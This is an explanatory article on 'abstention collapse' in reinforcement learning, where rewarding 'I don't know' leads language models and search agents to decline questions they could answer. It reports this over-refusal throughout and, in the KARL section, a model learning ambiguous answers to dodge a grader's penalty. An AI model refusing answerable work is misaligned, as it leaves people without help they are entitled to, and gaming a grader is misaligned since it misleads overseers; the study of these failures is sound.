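# Abstention collapse in reinforcement learning: how paying a model to decline can stop it learning hard tasks

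## How a reward for declining can stop a model learning

Abstention collapse is a training failure in which a language model comes to answer almost nothing. It can happen when developers train a model by reinforcement learning, which means scoring its responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely, and "I don't know" is one of the scored responses. To discourage the model from making things up, developers score abstention above a wrong answer. Most attempts at hard problems are wrong, so training makes the model more likely to abstain on them. Sometimes this continues until the model abstains even on problems it can solve. By then it has also stopped making the attempts that could have helped it learn to solve the others. Experimenters have produced the collapse on factual questions, logic puzzles and grade-school mathematics.

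### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call this assignment a policy, and training changes it by changing the model's weights. When a program can check the answers, no human has to score them. In the usual set-up, described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a response gets a reward of 1 if the checker finds its answer equivalent to a reference answer, and 0 if not.

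The reward alone is a poor guide to what should change. A score of 1 carries no news on a problem that the model always solves, and a lot on one that it nearly always fails. Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as how much better a particular action is than the average one in the same situation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), estimates that average by brute force. For each problem it samples a group of responses from the current model, scores them all, and computes for each one:

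advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 responses per question. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) used eight and, like some newer versions of GRPO, did not divide by the standard deviation. Within one group, this division changes the size of the update but not its direction, though the difference in size can matter across many groups.

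If every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives no learning signal. This is true whether the responses are all correct or all abstentions.

Many versions of GRPO also include a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood at the start. The penalty takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for responses that the trained model generates, averages it, and subtracts a multiple of the result (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*) from the training objective. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this penalty can fail to prevent a collapse, even though a model that used to answer everything and now answers nothing has moved a long way from its reference copy. This can happen because the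 penalty's effect weakens along with the reward signal.

### Why developers pay for abstention

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state formally that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Their example is a person's birthday, which a blind guess has about one chance in 365 of getting right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

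OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of this work for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Scoring by accuracy alone ranks o4-mini first and hides the fact that it made nearly three times as many errors.

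Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors, as some human exams do (India's engineering entrance exam, for one, and the American SAT in earlier years). Each question's instructions would name a confidence threshold t. A correct answer would score 1, "I don't know" would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1−t) points. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

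That proposal is for tests, and the test instructions state its threshold. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used the same scoring as a training reward, after first trying just telling models about the penalty. They gave 11 frontier models of the time three standard benchmarks, with prompts that permitted abstention and announced penalties from 1 to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of the answers wrong, and on grade-school mathematics the size of the penalty made almost no difference. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that a prompt cannot undo thousands of training steps that rewarded any answer over none, so they put the penalty into the reward itself. Their ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the size of the penalty.

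### Break-even accuracy

Suppose an answer has a chance q of being correct. Under the ternary reward its expected score is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering does better on average exactly when (1 + λ)q is greater than λ, which means q must be above the break-even accuracy, λ/(1+λ). Some papers call this value Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

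| Penalty λ | Break-even accuracy | Expected score of an attempt with a 10% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.10 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.80 |
| 4.5 | 82% | −3.95 |
| 10 | 91% | −8.90 |

Even at λ = 1, the mildest penalty in the table, the SimpleQA figures above give both models negative average scores, −0.51 for o4-mini and −0.04 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The more careful model scores much higher, as it should, but a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0, higher than either model.

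Abstention earns 0, but it is still effectively rewarded because training depends on the differences between rewards. We can see this by adding λ to each of the three rewards and dividing by 1 + λ. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns λ/(1+λ). GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so it computes the same advantages from either version. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers is therefore equivalent to giving every abstention half the reward of a correct answer, with no risk, and a penalty of 10 is equivalent to giving it ten elevenths.

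Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that when only success earns reward, a safe fallback is always worse than an attempt with a small chance of success. But simply adding an intermediate reward for the fallback makes training brittle.

### What happens inside one group

A single group of eight responses is enough to see where the trouble starts. Let λ be 1, and suppose that on some hard problem the model gets one answer right and five wrong, and abstains twice. The rewards add up to −4, so the mean is −0.5. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

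| Response | Number in group | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong | 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Abstaining | 2 | 0 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Answering gets a total advantage of 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so abstaining gets +1. After this update, the model is more likely to abstain on the problem, even though the group contains a solution to it.

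The correct response still has the largest advantage of the eight, so its line of reasoning becomes more likely relative to the five failed ones. But the failed responses also chose to answer, and their combined effect makes answering less likely overall. The model therefore learns to make better attempts, but fewer of them. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.71 here, would enlarge every advantage without changing its sign.

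The same eight responses have the opposite effect under the ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.125 leaves the correct answer with +0.875 and each of the other seven responses with −0.125. The total is +0.25 for the six answers and −0.25 for the two abstentions.

Abstaining earns 0, so its advantage is minus the group mean, and training favors abstaining whenever that mean is negative. With λ = 1, this happens when fewer than half of the attempts in the group succeed. Three correct answers out of the six attempts would have given a mean of zero, and the model would have needed four for the group to push it toward answering. The break-even accuracy therefore applies within each group, to the few attempts the model happened to make.

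Bottman and Oblomkov give the general form. Let a group of n responses contain k that take a certain payoff b, while the remaining responses try for a payoff r and succeed with probability p. Each of the k responses then has an expected advantage of

((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)

In any group that contains both abstentions and attempts, training favors abstaining if b, the reward for abstaining, is greater than p × r, the success rate of the attempts times the reward for a success. Adding λ to every score in the ternary reward lets us apply the formula, with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. With n = 8, k = 2, λ = 1 and one success in six attempts, the advantage for abstaining is 6/8 × (1 − 2/6) = 0.5, as in the table.

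### How the successes disappear

One such update does little harm, but the harm builds up over repeated updates. Each one makes the model more likely to abstain, so the next group contains fewer attempts and therefore fewer chances to succeed.

If 10% of a model's attempts at a problem succeed, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of containing at least one success to reinforce. If the model attempts the problem in only one response out of eight on average, with the same success rate per attempt, that chance falls to about 10%. The table extends this calculation, treating the responses as independent draws.

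| Share of responses that attempt the problem | Groups with at least one success | Groups made up only of abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57% | 0% |
| One in two | 34% | 0.4% |
| One in eight | 10% | 34% |
| One in 64 | 1% | 88% |

In the bottom row of the table, the model would have to be given the problem about 80 times to produce one group containing a success, compared with about 2 times in the top row. Its success rate per attempt is 10% in every row, so the difference comes entirely from how often it attempts the problem.

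Ordinary training with rewards of 1 and 0 also wastes groups. With eight attempts at a 10% success rate, 43% of groups contain only errors, so every attempt in them gets the same reward. But an all-wrong group doesn't change how often the model attempts the problem, so the next group still has a 57% chance of containing a correct answer. A group of only abstentions also leaves the model unchanged, but at that point the model hardly ever attempts the problem.

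Most of the few remaining attempts push the model further toward declining. In a group with seven abstentions and one attempt, again with λ = 1, the attempt's advantage is +0.875 if it succeeds and −0.875 if it fails. At a 10% success rate, the attempt gets the negative advantage nine times out of ten.

This arithmetic leaves out what the model might learn from its attempts. An advantage depends only on the rewards of the responses in the group, which reflect the model's current success rate. Suppose that practice would raise the success rate on this type of problem from 10% to 60%. With λ = 1, the expected score of answering would rise from −0.8 to +0.2. A developer who knew this would accept the early losses, but the update has no term for the future gain. Under rewards of 1 and 0, this omission does little harm because a failed attempt scores no lower than an abstention. When errors are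 penalized, failed attempts score below abstentions in every group, and the benefit of practice doesn't appear in the rewards until the success rate has risen.

Bottman and Oblomkov relate this to a known problem in decision theory, the rising bandit, in which one of several slot machines pays more the more often somebody plays it. A player who always goes by current payouts will leave that machine alone and never learn that its payouts rise. The outcome is less certain in training, because the model makes some attempts before abstention takes over, and its success rate may climb past break-even in time. Whether it does also depends on the kind of problem. Attempts at hard mathematics can build a skill because methods of calculation carry over from one problem to the next, whereas practice at guessing strangers' birthdays helps little because the birthdays follow no pattern.

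An update that makes "I don't know" more probable on a hard problem can also make it more probable on an easier one, because the same weights produce the responses to every prompt. As a result, the model can start to decline problems that it had a good chance of solving and would have been rewarded for solving.

### Telling collapse from justified abstention

A high abstention rate may be optimal under the reward. With λ = 10, a model that has an 85% chance of getting each problem right maximizes its score by abstaining on all of them, because answering would earn it an average of −0.65 per problem. If that seems too cautious, the problem is the choice of λ, since training has produced the behavior that the reward favors.

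Abstention is justified, in this sense, when the model's chance of being right is below break-even. Over-abstention means abstaining more often than is justified. With λ = 1, a model that declines problems on which 70% of its attempts would succeed loses an average of 0.4 points each time, even if it answers most other questions. Abstention collapse is the extreme case, where the model abstains on nearly everything, including problems it can solve.

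The logic-puzzle experiments of Mohamadi and colleagues show why we cannot tell which of these has occurred from the abstention rate alone. At penalties between 1 and 5, their models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, which is roughly the desired pattern. At a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything. Break-even accuracy is then 95%, so the result counts as a failure of training only if the model could solve some puzzles more reliably than that. To find out, an experimenter has to make the model answer each problem many times without abstaining, and compare its success rate with the break-even accuracy. Che and colleagues ran this check on factual questions.

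Forcing a model to answer measures only its current ability. If a model has a 10% success rate and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, abstaining scores better than answering at every step of training, so this test shows no problem. But if practice would have raised its success rate to 60%, the model ends up scoring 0 on problems where it could have averaged 0.2. Detecting that loss requires a second training run, from the same starting model, in which abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer.

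## Factual questions under a fixed reward for abstaining

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open-weight models on factual questions with the ternary reward at λ = 1. One run ended with the model abstaining on every question. They traced the failure to groups in which the model gets no answer right, and designed a training method, also called KARL, to avoid it.

The models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, a collection of Google search queries. The models answered from memory in at most 64 tokens, without reasoning first, and the prompt told them to answer "I don't know" if they were uncertain. GRPO sampled eight responses per question, and each run went through the questions once. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.001, a fortieth of the one in *DeepSeekMath*.

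To score a response, a program first searched it for phrases such as "I don't know" and counted any match as an abstention. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then compared the remaining responses with the reference answers. Gao and colleagues split the job because the model in training learned to give ambiguous responses when the larger model did all the sorting. These responses could pass as correct if they happened to contain the right answer and as abstentions if they didn't, so the model avoided the penalty for errors.

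The table gives results on held-out NaturalQuestions. The binary reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. The last column is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which equals the average ternary reward multiplied by 100.

| Model and training | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompting only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
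| Llama, binary reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | +12.6 |
| Llama, ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 |
| Qwen, prompting only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, binary reward | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen, ternary reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | +6.8 |

The binary reward raised Llama's share of correct answers by 17.6 points. Since Llama had abstained on only 6% of the questions before training, at least 11.6 of those points came from questions it used to get wrong. It also improved on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions outside the training data, from 55.8% to 66.0%. So practice can help even with factual recall, though less obviously than with mathematics. (Qwen's 14-point gain is harder to read, because all of it could have come from the third of the questions that Qwen used to decline.)

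Under the ternary reward, Llama finished 21.4 points below the binary run and slightly below the untrained model. Some of this drop is expected from a model that maximizes the reward. When λ = 1, break-even accuracy is 50%, so such a model declines questions it would get right 40% of the time and loses those correct answers. Both ternary runs beat the untrained and binary-trained models in the last column, so even Qwen's 83% abstention rate alone doesn't show that it abstains too often.

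Gao and colleagues tried batch sizes (the number of questions in each training step) of 64, 128 and 256, and the result is much clearer at 64. The share of correct responses dropped early in the ternary runs at all three sizes. At 64, the abstention rate rose to 100%, every group became uniform, and learning stopped. The ternary figures in the table presumably come from one of the larger batch sizes, since the models in it still answer some questions.

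### The abstention trap

To find out what was pushing the models toward abstention, Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from both models, on NaturalQuestions and the trivia collection TriviaQA, and sorted the groups by content. They set aside groups whose responses were all of one kind and groups with only correct and wrong answers, since these don't bear directly on abstention. That left groups with wrong answers and abstentions, groups with correct answers and abstentions, and groups with all three. The first type dominated, as we should expect, since a model that sometimes responds "I don't know" to a question usually can't answer it correctly.

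In a group like that, abstaining earns the highest reward, so its advantage is always positive. Gao and colleagues call the result an "abstention trap". Early in training, these groups push the model toward abstaining before it has had time to improve its answers, and once it abstains on everything, it cannot recover.

A smaller penalty does not weaken the push from these groups if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, a study of search agents, prove this for a group of G responses with k abstentions and G − k wrong answers. The mean reward is −λ(G − k)/G and the standard deviation is λ√(k(G − k))/G. Both are proportional to λ, so λ cancels:

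advantage of abstaining = √((G − k)/k)

advantage of a wrong answer = −√(k/(G − k))

In a group of eight responses with one abstention and seven errors, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and each error gets −0.38. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the break-even accuracy from 50% to 9% but does not change either advantage. Groups without a correct answer therefore keep their full weight in training even when the developer sets a small penalty for errors.

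Each of these updates may be reasonable on its own, since abstaining is probably right on a question where none of eight responses is correct. The harm comes from their effect on other questions. After ternary training on NaturalQuestions alone, Llama's abstention rate on BioASQ rose from 0.3% to 57.0%, and its correct answers fell from 55.8% to 39.0%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, abstention rose from 2.1% to 28.1% and correct answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. Abstention rose much less on the grade-school mathematics of GSM8K, where Llama was already right 83.7% of the time. It went from 0.5% to 3.0%, and accuracy increased slightly.

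The trap may also help explain why Qwen ended up abstaining so much more than Llama. Qwen abstained on about a third of the questions before training, so far more of its early groups than Llama's would have contained an abstention to reinforce. But Qwen could also answer fewer of the questions correctly, which would justify more abstention anyway.

### KARL's reward

KARL replaces the fixed reward for abstaining with one that depends on the rest of the group. For each question:

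1. The model produces its eight responses, and the checker marks them.
2. If at least one response is correct, KARL treats the question as solvable. Correct answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1.
3. If no response is correct, KARL treats the question as beyond the model's knowledge. Abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

In the previous section, the ternary reward pushed the model toward abstaining in a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. Under KARL's reward, the same group's mean is −0.75. Relative to that mean, the correct answer gets +1.75 and each of the other seven responses gets −0.25, for a total of +0.5 for answering and −0.5 for abstaining. In groups with a correct answer, KARL's reward is equivalent to the binary reward at twice the scale.

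In groups without a correct answer, the new reward favors abstaining as strongly as before. Abstentions now earn 2 points more than errors instead of 1, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference, just as it removes λ. In a group with two abstentions and six errors, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 under either reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to these groups, so we shouldn't expect the new reward to prevent it on its own. When they trained Llama with this reward alone, it got 36.0% correct, still abstained on 50.0% and got 14.0% wrong, nearly the same as in the ternary run.

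### Two stages

KARL also splits training into two equal stages. In the first, half of the questions use the binary reward and the rest use KARL's own. When no response in a group is correct, the binary reward gives them all the same score, so the group doesn't push the model toward answering or abstaining. This removes the trap for those questions while the model practices answering. Training on the other half keeps the model from giving up abstention altogether. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

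Trained with both stages, Llama got 42.7% of NaturalQuestions correct, abstained on 40.6% and got 16.7% wrong. It answered slightly more questions correctly than the untrained model and made fewer than a third as many errors. Qwen got 26.3% correct, abstained on 49.5% and got 24.2% wrong.

KARL's advantage over the ternary run depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Gao and colleagues use a score called Rely, which multiplies the share of questions answered by the share not answered wrongly, then adds the share abstained on times the share correct. A model that always abstains scores 0. On Qwen, KARL scores 51.3 and the ternary run scores 26.0. Under the ternary reward, however, KARL gets +2.1 and the ternary run gets +6.8. A developer who considers an error as bad as a correct answer is good would therefore prefer the ternary model, which abstains on 83% of the questions.

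For Llama, the ranking under the ternary reward is reversed, with KARL scoring +26.0 and the ternary run +23.4. The ternary run therefore missed a policy that scores higher on the reward it was maximizing, so it abstained too often by that reward's own standard. KARL's lead is small on NaturalQuestions but grows to 13.2 points on BioASQ. On this score, KARL beats the ternary run for both models on all three question sets outside the training data (TriviaQA, BioASQ and the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge).

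Gao and colleagues also varied the share of first-stage questions under the binary reward, using Llama:

| Binary share in stage one | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| 25% | 42.4% | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 39.3% | 47.0% | 13.7% |
| 100% | 55.5% | 0% | 44.5% |

The last row shows the opposite of abstention collapse. A first stage with only the binary reward eliminated abstention, and the second stage couldn't restore it, even though it gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions with no correct response. Training can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and this model never produced "I don't know". The middle rows are harder to explain, because more binary reward should reduce abstention, yet abstention rises from 35.5% in the 25% row to 47.0% in the 75% row. Variation between runs could explain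 some of that rise, which makes the choice of 50% look less precise than the table suggests.

The length of the first stage had a steadier effect. As it grew from none of the training to all of it, correct answers rose from 36.0% to 50.6%, abstention fell from 50.0% to 18.0%, and wrong answers rose from 14.0% to 31.4%. Because of the added wrong answers, the longest first stage did not give the best ternary score, which peaked when training was split evenly between the stages.

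Group size matters because KARL uses only the group of responses to estimate whether a question is solvable. With four responses instead of eight, correct answers fell to 32.2% and abstention rose to 56.8%, since a small group often contains no correct answer even when the model could have produced one. Sixteen responses did about as well as eight but required more computation.

KARL worked well with hard training data but less well with easy data. Training on questions that the untrained Llama answered correctly only about 10% of the time produced 43.0% correct answers, 38.6% abstentions and 18.4% wrong answers. These results were almost the same as those from training on the standard set, where the initial success rate was about 40%. When the initial success rate was about 90%, nearly every group contained a correct answer, so KARL almost never rewarded abstention, and the resulting model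 abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

### The same reward without a collapse

Gao and colleagues took their ternary baseline from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), whose main experiments used the same reward and the same two base models without collapse. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions paired with retrieved web pages, and tested with and without retrieved documents. With them, Llama's correct answers on CRAG rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. On a subset so hard that almost no method answered correctly, the trained model abstained 84.5% of the time, which is close to what a developer would want.

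Both papers report results on NaturalQuestions without retrieval, so we can compare them. Each cell gives the rate for prompting alone, then the rate after ternary training.

| Model and study | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Gao and colleagues | 38.7% → 34.9% | 6.0% → 53.6% | 55.3% → 11.5% |
| Llama, Wei and colleagues | 43.9% → 43.8% | 6.9% → 25.3% | 49.2% → 30.9% |
| Qwen, Gao and colleagues | 23.0% → 11.9% | 32.5% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 5.1% |
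| Qwen, Wei and colleagues | 27.7% → 23.5% | 12.2% → 51.5% | 60.1% → 25.0% |

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Without retrieval, ternary training in *TruthRL* lowered the share of correct answers for both models on all four question sets, though usually only slightly for Llama. The large gains in correct answers came when Llama was given retrieved documents to read.

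Wei and colleagues also found that, during training, abstention became more common in groups of wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups that contained an abstention and at least one correct answer. They take this as evidence that GRPO adjusts the credit for abstaining to suit the question. But a correct answer in the group doesn't guarantee that the update will discourage abstaining. The update still favors abstaining in the group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions.

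They also tried a fixed version of the idea behind KARL's reward. Before training, they sampled 256 responses to each question and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct. They then gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on the marked questions. This lowered the difference between the correct and wrong answer rates on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed. KARL avoids this problem by judging each question afresh.

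### Batch size and data

Batch size alone can't explain the difference between the studies. Wei and colleagues used the same batch size (64), learning rate and KL coefficient (0.001) as the run that collapsed. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the ternary training on the CRAG questions with that batch size and groups of eight, and their model still averaged 67% accuracy on a broad abstention benchmark.

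The amount of training differed greatly, however. Pan and colleagues count only 656 questions in the CRAG training set, so one pass through it takes about 10 batches of 64, and they stopped after 20. One pass through the 19,200 questions in the KARL experiments takes 300 batches of 64, or 75 batches of 256. Smaller batches give the model more updates per pass at the same learning rate, so part of the apparent effect of batch size in those experiments may come from the number of updates. This can't be the whole explanation, because correct answers fell early in the ternary runs at every batch size.

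The questions probably matter more. Before training, Llama answers slightly more CRAG questions correctly than incorrectly when given web pages, so answering earns a positive average score under the ternary reward. When it answers NaturalQuestions from memory, it loses 16.6 points per hundred questions. This fits Che and colleagues' theory that collapse happens only if answering every question loses points overall.

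Two further experiments in *TruthRL* help to test this explanation. In one, Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5, which increases the break-even accuracy to 75%. Llama's accuracy on CRAG as a whole was far below that, so answering every question now earned a lower reward than abstaining on every question. Yet the trained model abstained on only 33.7% of the questions. Average accuracy below the break-even point is evidently not enough to cause a collapse, at least in a short training run.

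In the other experiment, they replaced the language model that checked answers during training with a simple rule-based checker. The model being trained then abstained on about 96% of the questions and got essentially none right. Reference answers rarely list every acceptable wording, so a rigid checker marks many good answers as wrong, and the success rate measured during training can be far below the real one. This comparison is the most informative because the collapse happened on CRAG, where the same reward had worked well with a better checker. It shows that using CRAG questions doesn't prevent a collapse, and it suggests that a low enough measured success rate can cause one even with little training data.

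The models in *TruthRL* reasoned step by step, using up to 2,048 tokens, before answering, whereas those in the KARL experiments had to answer at once. The effect of this difference hasn't been tested. Reasoning raises the success rate on some questions, and it might also help a model tell the questions it can answer from those it can't, which would limit the spread of abstention between them. Ternary training on NaturalQuestions at a batch size of 64, with reasoning allowed, would show how much of the difference in results is due to reasoning.

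## Search agents that refuse for a small reward

A search agent is a language model that queries a search tool, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. Developers usually reward only correct final answers, so the agent gains nothing by admitting that its searches failed. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes a test of Search-R1, an agent trained with rewards only for exact matches with the reference answer. On unanswerable questions, Search-R1 abstained in under 1% of episodes and gave wrong answers in 94%, even when the search tool refused the request.

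In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the obvious remedy, rewarding the agent for abstaining, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models in the KARL experiments. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and "not enough information" earned a fixed reward, which they varied from 0 to 0.8. In some runs, a reward of 0.05 was enough to make the model abstain on 99.9% of the test questions.

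### One step against many

One test question is what happened to the Curonians who lived where Erich Zakowski was born. A trained model first searched for Zakowski and found that he was born in East Prussia. Its second search returned passages about a medieval Baltic tribe that merged with its neighbors, and the model considered giving the merger as its answer. It then searched for Curonians in East Prussia and found the reference answer, that the Soviet Union expelled them.

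Any of these steps could have failed. If each of three steps succeeds 70% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 34% of the time. Abstaining takes one step, which the model can take before searching, and it always earns its reward.

Zhang and colleagues call the resulting bias "lazy refusal". Their reward doesn't penalize searches, so a long search is a disadvantage only because it is less likely to succeed. Penalizing searches can cause a related failure. In a preliminary experiment in *SAAS* (2026), a fixed penalty on search calls led an agent to skip searches it needed, and its performance collapsed late in training.

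### Fixed rewards, with and without a cold start

The agent could take up to 20 turns, and each search returned five 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Training used GRPO with 16 sampled responses per question and no KL penalty, and made five passes over 5,000 questions. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the answers.

The runs "from scratch" applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen. The other runs began with a cold start, in which Qwen learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by gpt-oss-120b. After the cold start alone, Qwen answered 53.0% of the test questions correctly and never abstained.

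The results below are averages over three collections of multi-step questions, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Precision is the share of the model's answers, excluding abstentions, that are correct. RA-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of all questions answered correctly.

| Start | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstaining | Precision | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
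| From scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% | 49.6 |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% | 0 |
| From scratch | 0.10 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% | 0 |
| From scratch | 0.20 | 0% | 92.1% | 0% | 0 |
| Cold start | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% | 55.6 |
| Cold start | 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% | 55.3 |
| Cold start | 0.40 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% | 56.1 |
| Cold start | 0.60 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 75.0% | 55.0 |
| Cold start | 0.80 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% | 54.0 |

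A wrong answer carries no penalty here, so the break-even accuracy equals the reward for abstaining, which is 5% when the reward is 0.05. The same model learned to answer 49.3% of the questions correctly when abstaining earned nothing. Always abstaining is a collapse because it earns 0.05 per question, about a tenth of what that model would have earned.

The cold-start run at 0.80 is odd in the opposite way to the collapse, which happened even though always abstaining was a terrible policy. Here the model kept answering, although its average reward on the test questions would be 0.426 + 0.80 × 0.441 = 0.78, slightly less than the 0.80 for always abstaining.

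### Why 0.05 was enough

GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains much of this. In groups without a correct answer, it cancels the size of the reward for abstaining, just as it cancels λ. With 14 wrong answers and two abstentions in a group of 16, each abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the reward is 0.05 or 0.80.

A correct answer in the group makes training discourage abstention, but only weakly. If one of the 14 wrong answers were correct instead, each abstention would get an advantage of −0.08. It would take 34 such groups to offset one group with no correct answer.

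We can average over the possible groups to find the success rate at which the two pushes balance. In the table, we count only the reward for the final answer and treat attempts as independent.

| Abstentions in a group of 16 | Success rate needed to favor answering |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 15% |
| 8 | about 18% |
| 14 | about 35% |

All three figures are far above the nominal break-even accuracy of 5%, and they rise as the model abstains more. If a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a question, training doesn't push it toward abstaining on that question while it abstains rarely. But if updates on other questions make abstention common, training starts to push it toward abstaining on this question too, even though its accuracy is still above the nominal break-even.

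Whether this explains the whole collapse depends on how many questions the untrained model nearly always failed. In *BAPO*, a study of a different search-agent method, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prompted the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search. It got 43.0% correct on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 21.5% on MuSiQue, the two sources of Zhang and colleagues' training questions. Both averages are above 15%, but many individual questions could still have had success rates near zero. Zhang and colleagues also required a stricter output format, with citations, which may have lowered the initial success rate.

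A judge also scored how well the citations covered the necessary evidence, and this score had a weight of 3 in the advantage, compared with 2 for the final-answer reward. The coverage score should favor searching once some responses cite useful passages. If none do, every response gets the same coverage score, and the final-answer reward has more influence.

The cold start both raised the success rate, so fewer groups lacked a correct answer, and removed abstentions, so there were fewer to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues trained some models on a mixture of successful searches and abstentions, but didn't follow this with reinforcement learning. Adding that step would show how much of the protection comes from skill.

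### Adding unanswerable questions

Another way to teach abstention is to train on some questions that have no answer. Zhang and colleagues made 10%, 20% or 30% of the training set unanswerable and used the ordinary binary reward, presumably counting abstention as the correct response to those questions. With 30%, the model trained from scratch abstained on 52.2% of the ordinary test questions and got 30.5% right. With the same mixture after a cold start, the model abstained on only 1.8% and got 55.7% right.

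The from-scratch result makes sense if the model couldn't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Always abstaining earns 0.30 per question on this mixture. Answering everything earns 0.70 times the success rate on answerable questions, which is more only if that rate exceeds 43%. The from-scratch model reached 47.2% when the training set contained no unanswerable questions, so its success rate was probably below 43% for much of its training.

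After the cold start, the model almost never abstained, so training had few abstentions to reinforce. The binary first stage in the KARL experiments had the same effect. But this can't be the full explanation, because the model learned to abstain with fixed rewards after the same cold start. The fixed-reward runs could reward abstention on any question, while these runs could reward it on at most 30%.

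### A reward that depends on the question

Zhang and colleagues' own method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), pays more for abstaining on questions that the model is likely to get wrong. Before the main training, a version of the model that doesn't abstain attempts each question, which gives an estimated success rate p. The base reward for abstaining is then

1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ

The "courage" factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. The lower limit of 0.05 keeps the reward from reaching 1 on questions that the model never solved.

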